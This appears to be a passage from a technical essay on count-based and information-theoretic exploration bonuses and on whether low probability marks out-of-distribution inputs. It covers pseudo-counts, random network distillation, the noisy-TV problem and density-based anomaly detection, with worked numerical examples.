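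With three tosses, all signs agree a quarter of the time, and the squared average is 1. Otherwise the signs split two to one, and the squared average is 1/9. The expected value is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 1/9 = ⅓. A single coin never gives ⅓, so Lobel and colleagues toss d coins at every visit and take the mean of their squared averages, which divides the variance of the estimate by d.

Lobel and colleagues train a neural network to predict the tosses from the state, because keeping a separate record of tosses for every state would be no better than keeping a count. The tosses are random, so the network can't predict them individually. If the same state appears three times with three different sets of signs, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average. Squaring the network's d outputs, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives about 1/√N, which is the bonus itself.

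The network also generalises. If it can't distinguish two images, one seen three times and the other five, it averages all eight sets of signs and gives both a count of about eight. Unlike density-based pseudo-counts, the method works with any type of network and with batch training.

The coin-flip network fails most seriously on states unlike anything in its training data. Its outputs there tend to be close to zero, like the average of an enormous number of coin tosses, so the strangest states would get almost no bonus. To prevent this, Lobel and colleagues add the output of a second network with fixed random weights, scaled so that a new state starts with a count of about 1. The first network learns to cancel this addition as it trains on the state.

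Coin flipping recovered the true counts in picture-based versions of two small grid tasks where those counts were known, and the other pseudo-count methods did not. These tests show that coin flipping can count states that recur, but they can't show what the right count is for a state that never recurs, because there is no true count to compare it with.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND), described in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), measures novelty by prediction error. It uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each state into a list of numbers. The predictor network is trained to reproduce the target's output on the states the agent visits. The novelty score is the squared difference between the two outputs, which should be small for states like those the predictor has trained on and large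 for others.

The method is simple and popular, but its score is hard to interpret. Lobel and colleagues point out that an error of a given size doesn't correspond to any number of visits, and that how fast the error falls depends on the details of training. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) adds that the method needs a suitable random target, and that the signal fades over time as the predictor generalises. In the extreme case, which the 2018 paper acknowledges, a sufficiently powerful training method could find a predictor that copies the target on every possible input, so nothing would look new.

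*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution instead of keeping it fixed. This makes the method more like coin flipping, since the predictor again has to learn from random labels. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, but a neural network produces them, so similar states may well have similar distributions.

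Zanger, Wu and colleagues (February 2026) gave the RND error a more precise meaning in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*. They related it to a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree near the training data and disagree elsewhere, so the variance of their predictions is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty.

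The proof concerns networks of infinite width, where training has a simple effect. A member starts with a random function f₀. After training on inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, its output at a new input x is

f₀(x) + Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ)).

Each bracket is the correction that training made at one training input, and the weights wᵢ depend on how the network relates x to that input. All members share the same labels and weights, so they differ only in f₀(x) − Σ wᵢf₀(xᵢ), the part of the random starting function that training did not correct.

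In RND, the predictor starts as a random function u₀ and is trained on labels from the target g. Its initial error is e₀ = u₀ − g. After training, the error at x is e₀(x) − Σ wᵢe₀(xᵢ), which is the same expression with e₀ in place of f₀. Because u₀ and g are independent random functions of the same kind, their difference has twice the variance of either. The expected squared RND error is therefore twice the variance of the ensemble. One formula in the paper omits this factor of two, but its proof sketch and a later theorem include it.

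For example, suppose there is one training input, the random starting functions have variance 1, and their values at x and at the training input have a correlation of 0.9. If the weight is also 0.9, the ensemble variance at x is 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19, and the expected RND error is 0.38. If the correlation and weight are both zero, the ensemble variance is 1 and the expected RND error is 2.

A single RND model with only one output can be far from this average. Practical versions have many outputs. Zanger and colleagues prove that half the average error of K outputs has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. It typically deviates from the true value by √(2/K) of that value, which is 141% for one output and about 6% for 512.

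The proof also implies that the ensemble's variance does not depend on the labels, so the members of an ensemble trained on wrong answers agree just as closely near their data as those of one trained on correct answers. It further implies that after complete training, RND's error is zero at every training input, whether the agent visited it once or a thousand times. RND then measures whether there is similar data but does not count repeat visits. The gradual fall in error that makes RND useful as an exploration bonus presumably comes from incomplete training and from visits to nearby states.

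Besides infinite width, the result assumes that the predictor, target and ensemble members share an architecture, and that training runs to convergence in infinitely small steps on the whole dataset. Infinitely wide networks also don't learn new internal features, although learning them is a large part of what practical networks do. The result also assumes a fixed dataset, so it fits offline learning, where RND can serve as a pessimism penalty, better than exploration, where the agent keeps adding data.

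Zanger and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer networks, using 10 training points and 5,000 test points, each made up of three random numbers. The gap between RND and the ensemble shrank sharply as the networks widened. This supports the theory, but such a small test doesn't show how closely RND matches an ensemble for large networks that learn from images or text.

### Counting chains of reasoning

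Counting is hardest for long answers from language models, because two nearly identical texts may differ in the one step that matters. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) rejects density models as impractical for training on human preferences, partly because they must raise a response's probability each time they are trained on it. It uses coin flipping to count prompts and responses instead.

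In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried hashing while training a model to solve mathematics problems. They reduced the model's internal vectors for all the word fragments in the problem and response to a single vector. For this, they considered using the last vector, the one before it, or the average of them all. SimHash then turned this single vector into a code, and responses with rarer codes earned a larger bonus.

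Most responses landed in the same cell or in neighbouring ones. When nearly every response falls in a crowded cell, nearly all of them get the same small bonus. In a cell with 10,000 visits, the bonus of 1/√n is 0.01 for both a routine calculation and an entirely new line of argument. Dai and colleagues concluded that a single fixed vector can't adequately describe a long chain of reasoning and abandoned the method.

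The evidence for this explanation is limited to the distribution of visits across cells. Dai and colleagues report no test score for a model trained with the hashed bonus. Crowding could also mean that the responses really were alike. SimHash itself could also cause crowding, because its planes all pass through the origin. If every vector contains the same large component, the vectors fall on the same side of most planes even when they differ in other ways. Subtracting the average vector first might spread them out, but the published recipe omits this step. The result is good evidence against this recipe but weaker evidence against hashing in general.

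Dai and colleagues used two signals from the model. One is how improbable a response is under the model that generated it. The other comes from a network with several outputs, called heads, which each estimate the value of a partial response and can each train on a different sample of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of their estimates.

They prove that this disagreement approaches a constant times √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) under simplifying assumptions, including that value is a linear function of known features. Here φ is the list of features of the current state and action, and Λ is a matrix that adds up the features of all past state-action pairs. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the expression reduces to 1/√(N + λ), where λ is a small constant, so it extends counting to states that share features.

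In the proof, the heads disagree only because they train on different samples, so the constant is zero if every head trains on all the data. In the experiments, however, four heads averaged 48.5 on the benchmarks when each trained on all the data and 48.4 when each trained on half of it. Either the heads' different starting weights made them disagree enough, as in a deep ensemble, or the scores depended little on the bonus.

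### Similar under which representation?

When states don't repeat, these methods all measure how much past experience resembles the current state under some representation. In SimHash, two states are alike if they lie on the same side of each random plane, and in Martin and colleagues' method, they are alike if they share value features. With coin flipping and RND, similarity depends on how a neural network generalises, which nobody specifies directly. A high novelty score means only that the state is unusual in the respects the representation captures.

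A representation can therefore make an old state look new, as with the recoloured levels of Q*bert, or a new state look old, as when an original argument is placed in a cell that already has a high count. An exploring agent can recover from false novelty, because the bonus falls as it visits the state, but it may never discover a state that wrongly looks familiar. False familiarity is also the greater risk for a system that relies on a pessimism penalty, because it removes the penalty where the system has no relevant data.

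A high pseudo-count also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the system has learned anything about a state. Sasikumar observes that most of these methods use one representation to measure novelty and another to estimate value. In the Atari experiments of Bellemare and colleagues, the density model learned much faster than the value network, so a screen could stop counting as new while its value estimate was still poor. With exact counts, a larger N narrows the margin of error around an estimate. A larger pseudo-count does so only if the value estimate generalises across the states that the counter treats as alike.

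## What does rarity measure in information-theoretic terms?

Surprisal measures how unlikely an observation was, and information gain measures how much a learner learned from it. A rare state always has high surprisal, but its information gain can be as low as zero. This is why novelty bonuses based on information gain fade as an agent learns, while those based on surprisal keep rewarding it for watching random noise.

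### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a state with probability p is −log₂ p, in bits. A state with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. A state with probability 0.04 has a surprisal of 4.64 bits. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

Entropy is the average surprisal, with each state weighted by its probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because its surprising outcome seldom happens. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) point out in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

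The same definitions work for a batch if we use relative frequencies as the probabilities. A state that occurs N times in a batch of B has a surprisal of log₂(B/N) bits, so a state that occurs once in a batch of 8 has a surprisal of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If five of eight attempts at a problem give one answer, two give another and one gives a third, the surprisals of the three answers are 0.68, 2 and 3 bits. The average over the eight attempts is 1.30 bits, which is the entropy of the batch.

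If training rewards each attempt with its surprisal, the average reward is the entropy of the answers, so the model increases its reward by spreading its answers more evenly. Replacing one of the five copies of the most common answer with a new answer raises the average from 1.30 to 1.75 bits, and eight different answers give the maximum of 3 bits.

Surprisal estimated from a small batch is as unreliable as the count used to calculate it. An answer that appears once in eight attempts has an estimated surprisal of 3 bits, whether its true probability is 30% (1.74 bits) or 1% (6.64 bits).

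### Maximum-entropy exploration

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, made even coverage the whole objective. Their agent receives no reward from its environment. It tries to make the entropy of the states it visits as high as possible, using a collection of policies from which it picks one at random at the start of each run. The algorithm repeats four steps:

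1. Estimate what share of its time the agent spends in each state under the current collection.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the rate at which entropy would rise if its share grew.
3. Find a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible.
4. Add that policy to the collection with a small weight, and scale down the other weights to make room.

For a state with share p, the rate in step 2 is −ln p − 1. The reward is therefore the state's surprisal in nats, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The algorithm also adds a small number to p so that a state the agent has never visited doesn't have an infinite reward.

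For example, suppose the agent spends 90%, 9% and 1% of its time in three rooms, which gives an entropy of 0.52 bits. The third room has the highest surprisal, so the new policy sends the agent there and keeps it there. If the agent followed only that policy, the entropy would be zero. Giving the new policy a weight of 10% in the mixture changes the shares to 81%, 8.1% and 10.9%, and the entropy rises to 0.89 bits. The maximum for three rooms is 1.58 bits.

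Hazan and colleagues prove that this procedure gets as close as we like to the maximum if steps 1 and 3 are accurate enough. In their experiments, they divided continuous states into cells and counted visits. As its collection of policies grew, a simulated walking robot reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time. They compared this robot only with one that acted at random, so the experiments don't show whether the method explores better than a count-based bonus.

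Step 1 can take a lot of computation, because the agent has to run its policies repeatedly to see where they lead. Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, calculate a high-entropy policy without these runs. Their method explored about as well as methods that need them, though the tests were in deterministic grid worlds.

### Equal frequency, unequal count

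Suppose one state has occurred 4 times in 100 observations and another 400 times in 10,000. Both have a relative frequency of 4%, so both have a surprisal of 4.64 bits. But 1/√N, where N is the number of occurrences, is 0.5 for the first state and 0.05 for the second. If every visit produces a reward, the estimate of the second state's average reward is about ten times as precise.

Relative frequency measures how rare a state is, while the absolute count measures how much the learner knows about it. The two are easy to confuse because they rank states identically within a single batch, where n is the same for all of them. They can give different rankings when we compare collections of different sizes or follow one collection as it grows. An answer that occurs once in a batch of 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one that occurs once in a batch of 16 has a surprisal of 4 bits, but the learner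 has seen each answer only once.

The difference also affects when exploration stops. If an agent keeps spending 4% of its time in a state, the state's surprisal stays at 4.64 bits however long training lasts, while the 1/√N bonus shrinks towards zero. A maximum-entropy agent will therefore keep returning to rare states after it has learned everything about them. This is useful for gathering a balanced dataset before anyone has chosen a task, but wasteful if the aim is to resolve uncertainty.

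### Information gain and prediction gain

Information gain measures how far one observation moves a learner's beliefs. The learner has several hypotheses and gives each a weight, and these weights are the prior. After an observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The new weights are the posterior. Information gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is the sum over all hypotheses of

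posterior × ln(posterior/prior).

Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the learner gives each possibility a weight of 1/2. It therefore expects heads with probability 0.75. If the coin lands tails, the surprisal is 2 bits. The learner now knows the coin is fair, so the weight on that hypothesis doubles from 1/2 to 1, and the information gain is 1 bit. If the coin lands heads instead, the weights move only to 2/3 for two heads and 1/3 for fair, and the information gain is 0.08 bits.

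Once the coin has landed tails, the learner has nothing more to learn about it. Each further toss still has a surprisal of 1 bit, but its information gain is zero.

Prediction gain is the rise in a state's log-probability after the model has seen that state once more, or ln ρ′ − ln ρ in pseudo-count notation. If the first toss lands heads, the learner's probability for heads rises from 0.75 to 0.83, a prediction gain of 0.11 nats. If it lands tails, the probability of tails rises from 0.25 to 0.5, a gain of 0.69 nats. Bellemare and colleagues substitute prediction gain for information gain because it requires only two probabilities from the model, while computing how far all the weights have moved is often impractical for a complex model.

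### An upper limit on information gain

Bellemare and colleagues prove that, if N̂ is the pseudo-count of a state,

information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1/N̂, and prediction gain ≤ 1/√N̂.

The theorem has two main conditions. The density model must be a mixture, meaning it averages the predictions of simpler models and updates their weights by Bayes' rule, as in the coin example. Each simpler model must also be learning-positive, meaning that updating on a state never lowers the probability the model gives it. All the quantities in the theorem come from the same mixture.

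The first inequality holds because prediction gain equals information gain plus two terms that cannot be negative under the theorem's conditions. One is the divergence between the weights after the first sighting of the state and those after the second. The other is the average prediction gain of the simpler models.

For the rest, we can rearrange the pseudo-count formula as

1/N̂ = (ρ′/ρ − 1)/(1 − ρ′).

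The ratio ρ′/ρ is e^PG, where PG is the prediction gain, so 1/N̂ = (e^PG − 1)/(1 − ρ′). Since 1 − ρ′ is at most 1, 1/N̂ is at least e^PG − 1. This is at least both PG and PG², so PG is at most 1/N̂ and at most 1/√N̂.

For the state seen 4 times in 100 observations, the prediction gain is ln(0.0495/0.04), or about 0.21 nats, which is below both 1/N = 0.25 and 1/√N = 0.5. Plain counting has no hypotheses to reweight, so the table below uses the information gain of a Bayesian learner that makes the same predictions. The learner models the state's true frequency with a beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability.

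| State seen | Surprisal (bits) | Information gain (nats) | Prediction gain (nats) | 1/N | 1/√N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 8 | 3.00 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times in 100 | 4.64 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 400 times in 10,000 | 4.64 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

The state in the first row is the least surprising of the three, yet the learner gains the most information from seeing it again. The other two are equally surprising, but their information gains differ by a factor of almost a hundred.

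Bellemare and colleagues conclude that a bonus proportional to 1/√N̂ makes an agent explore at least as much as a bonus based on information gain. However, the theorem gives only an upper limit on information gain, so a high pseudo-count guarantees that one more sighting will yield little information, but a low one doesn't guarantee that it will yield much. If the mixture contains only one simple model, its weight is always 1, so information gain is zero whatever the pseudo-count.

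This information also concerns only how often states occur. The theorem therefore does not limit what a model can still learn about a state's reward or about whether a rare answer is correct, and low probability alone does not reliably predict that a model will fail on an input.

Neural networks don't reliably meet the conditions. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, found that an update to their image model could overshoot and lower the probability of the screen it had just been trained on. They treated any negative prediction gain as zero, so such a screen earned no bonus. The model also learned best with a constant learning rate, but pseudo-counts track real counts only if prediction gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They therefore multiplied the prediction gain by 0.1/√n.

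After a million frames, this factor is 0.0001. A prediction gain of 1 nat then gives a pseudo-count of about 10,000 and a bonus of 0.01. Under the theorem, the bonus can't be smaller than the prediction gain, but here it is a hundred times smaller, so the guarantee no longer holds. The method still worked well. In 52 of 57 Atari games, an agent with this bonus reached a higher top score than one using the earlier, simpler density model. The practical success of pseudo-counts is therefore not good evidence that they measure information gain.

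### Why a bonus of 1/N can explore too little

In the table, information gain is roughly 1/(2N), so it falls much faster than 1/√N. After N observations with standard deviation σ, the margin of error around an average is about σ/√N. One more observation typically moves the average by about σ/N, which is about 1/√N of that margin. For small moves, the Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the square of this fraction, which is 1/N. The 1/√N term reflects how much the learner still doesn't know, and information gain reflects how much of that uncertainty the next observation will resolve.

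Kolter and Ng (2009) show in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* that a bonus that shrinks this fast can fail permanently. For any bonus of at most β/N^p with p greater than 1/2, they can construct a problem where, with probability above 0.15, the agent falls short of the best policy by more than a fixed amount on an unlimited number of steps.

The proof uses two slot machines. One pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The other always pays slightly less than 3/4, an amount the agent is given in advance. For a bonus of 1/N, this fixed payment can be 0.70. After 22 plays, there is a 16% chance that the random machine has paid out 14 times or fewer. Its average is then at most 0.636, and the bonus of 1/22 raises its score to at most 0.682. The agent therefore switches to the fixed payment, if it hasn't already. It never switches back, because the random machine's average and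 count change only when the agent plays it. From then on, the agent loses about 0.05 per play.

A bonus of 1/√N would still be 0.21 after 22 plays, enough to keep the agent playing the better machine after the same bad luck. The typical error in the average also shrinks as 1/√N, so a large enough β can keep the bonus above the error with high probability. With a bonus of β/N, the error eventually exceeds the bonus for any β.

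Bellemare and colleagues combine this result with their own theorem. Where exact counting is possible, the information gained from the next observation is at most 1/N, so a bonus proportional to it belongs to the class that Kolter and Ng show cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour in every problem. The same is true of a bonus proportional to prediction gain.

This result concerns only a bonus for the next observation, so it doesn't mean that agents should ignore information gain. Bellemare and colleagues cite work by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter showing that maximising the sum of all future information gains leads to optimal behaviour. An agent that plans this way can accept a series of uninformative steps to reach an informative one.

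Kolter and Ng also recommend a 1/N bonus, because they judge success by a different standard: how closely an agent matches an ideal Bayesian agent. The ideal agent maximises its expected reward over a limited number of steps, given its prior. It may sensibly leave a machine untested if too few steps remain to benefit from the result. Kolter and Ng prove that an agent using a bonus of β/(1+N) performs almost as well as the ideal agent on all but a limited number of steps, where N includes any imaginary observations built into the prior.

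In a small test with five states and two actions, the 1/N bonus earned more than the 1/√N bonus after researchers tuned β for each. They stress that the test is too small to be a rigorous comparison. Even so, a bonus that explores too little to guarantee finding the best option can earn more than one that explores more when time is short.

### The noisy-television problem

If an agent in a maze earns reward for surprise, it may stay in front of a television showing random static because it can't predict the next image. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes this as confusing epistemic uncertainty with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment.

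If a television shows one of 1,000 images at random, each image has a surprisal of about 10 bits, even for an agent that knows the odds exactly. As *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) notes, seeking surprisal works well in deterministic environments, where an agent is surprised only by what it hasn't yet learned. It fails when the environment is random, because some surprise remains however much the agent learns.

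A bonus that grows with noise may be changing in the wrong direction. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) proves that, in bandit problems, the ideal exploration bonus never rises as observations become noisier. An agent with clean observations could add noise to them itself, so it can do at least as well as an agent that receives noisy ones. Average surprisal, however, does rise with noise, by 1 bit per observation when the standard deviation of bell-shaped noise doubles.

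Maximum-entropy exploration has the same weakness if each image counts as a state. In a maze with 100 ordinary positions and a television with 1,000 images, an agent that visits every state equally often spends 91% of its time watching television. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove a similar result for an example with three states. Every policy that maximises the entropy of visits goes to a random state and stays there, even though another action would reveal an unknown fact about how the environment works.

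For count-based bonuses, the result depends on what the agent counts. If the 1,000 images repeat, the agent has seen each one about ten times after 10,000 frames, so the bonus has fallen to 0.32, the same as for a corridor cell it has visited ten times. The agent eventually leaves, but only after spending as much time on the television as it would on 1,000 ordinary places.

If every noise image is a new state, the count never rises above one and the bonus stays at its maximum. Exact counting is then no better than surprisal.

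Pseudo-counts fall somewhere in between. Suppose the static fills a picture of 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades, and the density model learns the frequency of each shade separately for each pixel. After 10,000 frames, the model's frequencies still shift slightly with every frame, and these shifts add up over 1,764 pixels.

The pseudo-count of the next frame is therefore only about 0.4, so static registers as newer than a screen the agent has seen once. After a million frames, it is about 80. Prediction gain fades slowly here for the same reason, and is still 1.2 nats after the first 10,000 frames.

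An agent can avoid the problem by counting its choices instead of what it sees. UCB1 does this with slot machines. If an agent counts how often it has switched on the television, the bonus falls to 0.1 after a hundred times. This only works if the agent can recognise that it is in the same situation each time it chooses.

Another remedy is to measure novelty in a representation that leaves the noise out. Tao, François-Lavet and Pineau (2020), in *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration*, train a compact representation to keep what helps predict the effects of actions, then score a state by its average distance from its nearest neighbours among past states. Static doesn't help with prediction, so training does little to preserve it. However, their method assumes that actions have no random effects, so it doesn't test the problem directly.

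Even a bonus that fades can lead an agent to choose noise over information. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The agent must first commit for good to either inspection or play. If it chooses inspection, it finds out whether the alarm is ever going to ring, but from then on the display is blank. If it chooses play, it sees a stream of partly random outputs that follow a rule it already knows. The agent can watch for the alarm in both modes, so if it chooses inspection, it misses nothing it could learn from.

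If the agent adds up its count-based bonus over 64 steps or more, every policy with the highest total skips inspection, even though there are only four possible observations and their counts rise quickly. This is because variety increases the total. A thousand sightings of one observation give a total bonus of about 62, while 250 sightings of each of the four give about 121. An agent that inspects sees almost only zeros, so its total is lower. Rewarding surprisal also makes the agent skip inspection, for any discount factor between 0 and 1.

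The noise can also come from the agent itself. If a language model answered a problem with random six-digit numbers, nearly every answer would be new to its training history. Each answer would have a surprisal of about 20 bits and earn close to the maximum count-based bonus, although almost all would be wrong.

Information gain deals with the problem more directly, because it falls to zero once the agent knows how the noise behaves. Learning progress has the same advantage. It is the improvement in a model's prediction of an observation after an update, or prediction gain applied to what happens next. Hou and colleagues estimate it with a second network, trained to predict the size that the main model's errors had before its latest update. The reward is this predicted error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. For static, the two should be about equal, so the reward averages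 near zero.

Hou and colleagues report that their agent explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in noisy Atari games than agents using existing methods. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero. Their theorem shows only that the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, though they call it a monotone indicator of that gain. A large reward could still accompany a small gain.

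Viteri and colleagues prove a stronger result for information gain summed over time without discounting. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the prior rules none of them out, a policy that gathers strictly better evidence always gets a higher total. This result doesn't cover the alarm machine, because its delay could be any length, so there are infinitely many possible worlds. In that case, they find that some information-gain objectives are also maximized by policies that gather less evidence than the agent could have gathered.

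## Does low probability reliably mark inputs on which a model will fail?

Low probability does not reliably mark inputs on which a model will fail. A model can fail on inputs to which it assigns high probability and do well on inputs that were absent from its training data. Penalising rare inputs makes sense if rare inputs tend to be out-of-distribution (OOD) and models tend to be wrong about OOD inputs. Both assumptions are reasonable rules of thumb, but each has well-documented exceptions.

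The link between low probability and failure is stronger for whole collections of inputs than for single inputs. The number of states seen exactly once gives a good estimate of how much a learner has yet to see. Under some assumptions, it also sets a lower limit on how often a language model will state falsehoods.

### Foreign images that look more probable than familiar ones

An obvious way to catch OOD inputs is to train a density model on the main model's training data and refuse to answer when an input's density is low. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea behind this filter on images, using Glow, a network that computes an exact density for any image. They trained one copy on small photographs of animals and vehicles and another on pictures of clothing, then measured the surprisal of new images.

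The table gives surprisal in bits per pixel value, so a lower figure means a more probable image.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers, SVHN) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits, MNIST) |

Both models assigned higher probability to the unfamiliar images. Summed over the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10-sized image, the average house number had about 3,300 bits less surprisal than the average familiar photograph. A filter that rejects low-density images would therefore reject the familiar photographs first.

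The problem also appeared in two other kinds of density model. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few extreme images were not the cause. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected a term in Glow's formula that measures how much the network stretches the space around an image, but the problem remained when they held that term constant. They instead attribute the gap in scores to the mean and variance of the two sets of images and to the curvature of the model's density.

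A simple case shows how variance can cause this. Suppose a model has learned that a number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Numbers from another source with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 cluster closer to the peak, so their average surprisal is 0.375 nats lower than that of the training data. Such differences add up over thousands of pixels. A model fitted to the narrow data instead gives the wide data 1.5 nats more surprisal on average. The image models had the same asymmetry, as Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to the animals and vehicles.

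### The most probable point is not a typical one

In high dimensions, the point with the highest density can be in a region where samples almost never fall. For example, a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, where each coordinate is an independent number with mean 0 and variance 1, has its highest density at the origin. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is close to 1,000. Samples therefore lie about √1000, or 31.6, from the origin, with 95% between 30.2 and 33.0.

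In a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density at the origin is e^500 times the density at distance 31.6. Samples still almost never fall near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a 1,000-dimensional ball divides its volume by 2^1000, which more than cancels the higher density.

The same happens with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, with a surprisal of 152 bits, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. A typical sequence has about 100 tails and a surprisal of about 469 bits.

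The typical set is the set of outcomes whose surprisal is close to the average. This suggests a better test, which flags inputs with unusually high or low surprisal. It would catch the origin and the run of heads. However, it would miss a point with one coordinate at 31.6 and the other 999 at zero, which has the same density as a typical sample but looks nothing like one.

### Density depends on coordinates, and counts depend on cells

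Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that low density would not reliably mark anomalies even if the density model were exactly right. Density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so measuring the same data on a different scale lowers density where the new scale spreads points apart and raises it where the scale squeezes them together.

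Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 cm, and the probability density at side length x is 2x. Large cubes then have a higher density than small ones. If we record each cube's volume instead, the density becomes 2/(3x), which is higher for small cubes. If we record the area of a face, every cube has a density of 1. The densities differ even though all three measurements contain the same information.

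Counts have the same weakness, because they depend on how someone chooses the cells. The table gives expected counts for 1,000 of these cubes sorted into ten equal cells, once by side length and once by volume. For each of two cubes, it lists the expected number in that cube's cell.

| Side of cube | Density by side | Density by volume | Count, cells by side | Count, cells by volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
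| 0.05 cm | 0.10 | 13.3 | 10 | 215 |
| 0.98 cm | 1.96 | 0.68 | 190 | 68 |

An exploration bonus of 1/√N would be larger for the small cube under one choice of cells and larger for the large cube under the other. A pessimism penalty would reverse in the same way.

Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, a change of coordinates can make any distribution uniform. Every point then has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor the typical-set test can distinguish one point from another. Other changes of coordinates can put the points in almost any order of density.

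The argument assumes that, with unlimited data, whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how we represent it. Some may reject this principle. A defender of density tests could reply that pixels are a sensible scale for images, but that is a claim about which differences matter, and Le Lan and Dinh conclude that such claims need to be explicit.

Text is made of discrete symbols, so a change of coordinates doesn't alter the probability of an exact sentence. But whether an output counts as rare still depends on the choice of cells. If a model can phrase an answer in 1,000 ways and gives each a probability of 0.05%, the answer has a probability of 50% even though every phrasing is rare.

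### How well do current detectors work?

Many OOD detectors use a classifier trained on familiar data instead of a density model. They check either how uncertain the classifier's label is or how far its internal features for the input lie from those for the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither check measures whether an input comes from a different distribution.

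They tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. At those thresholds, the checks based on label uncertainty also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did worse, accepting more than 90% of the examples from each of two other datasets.

A classifier's uncertainty about the label can be a misleading sign of whether an input is unfamiliar. The classifier may rightly be unsure about a familiar photograph that shows two objects and fits two labels. It can also be confident about an unfamiliar input, because it has to choose among the labels it knows. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* (2023) illustrates this with a classifier trained on handwritten digits, which can label a shoe a "2" with full confidence.

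A score based on a classifier's features can miss unfamiliar inputs because the classifier learns only the distinctions that separate its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. The feature-based score ranked a random dog as more unfamiliar than a random image from the training classes with probability 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

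Detection improves slowly as models get larger. As a best case, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell familiar features from foreign ones, which requires examples of the foreign images in advance. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's ranking score was more than 0.05 below perfect on a hard set, and existing detectors did worse.

More data doesn't necessarily improve detection of out-of-distribution inputs. As familiar data accumulates, epistemic uncertainty about the model's weights shrinks, and in one experiment detection became worse. Disagreement between models raises the same concern, since they may all give the same label to a foreign input.

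Li and colleagues also explain why a better density model can be a worse detector. We want to compare how probable an input is under the foreign and familiar distributions, but a density model gives only its probability under the familiar one. Suppose familiar numbers have mean 0, foreign numbers have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. If we rank numbers by their density under the correct familiar model, a random foreign number is ranked as less probable than a random familiar one about 86% of the time. Ranking from smallest to largest value puts the foreign number higher 92% of the time, but we would have to know that foreign numbers tend to be larger.

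These results don't rule out detection when we know roughly what kind of foreign inputs to expect. Li and colleagues found that adding an "anything else" category worked if the foreign examples used in training resembled those that appeared later, but failed when the later ones looked more like the familiar classes.

### An unfamiliar input is not always a wrong answer

Even a perfect OOD detector would not reliably identify a model's errors, because a model can be right about some out-of-distribution inputs and wrong about others. When a hospital replaces its scanner, the new images come from a different distribution, but the correct diagnoses are the same and a good model may still find them. A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog", however, will always mislabel a photograph of an aeroplane. Treating both kinds of input as dangerous can make a model less accurate on the first kind.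 When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be unsure about a broad set of outlier images, its accuracy on altered but recognisable images fell by more than 10%.

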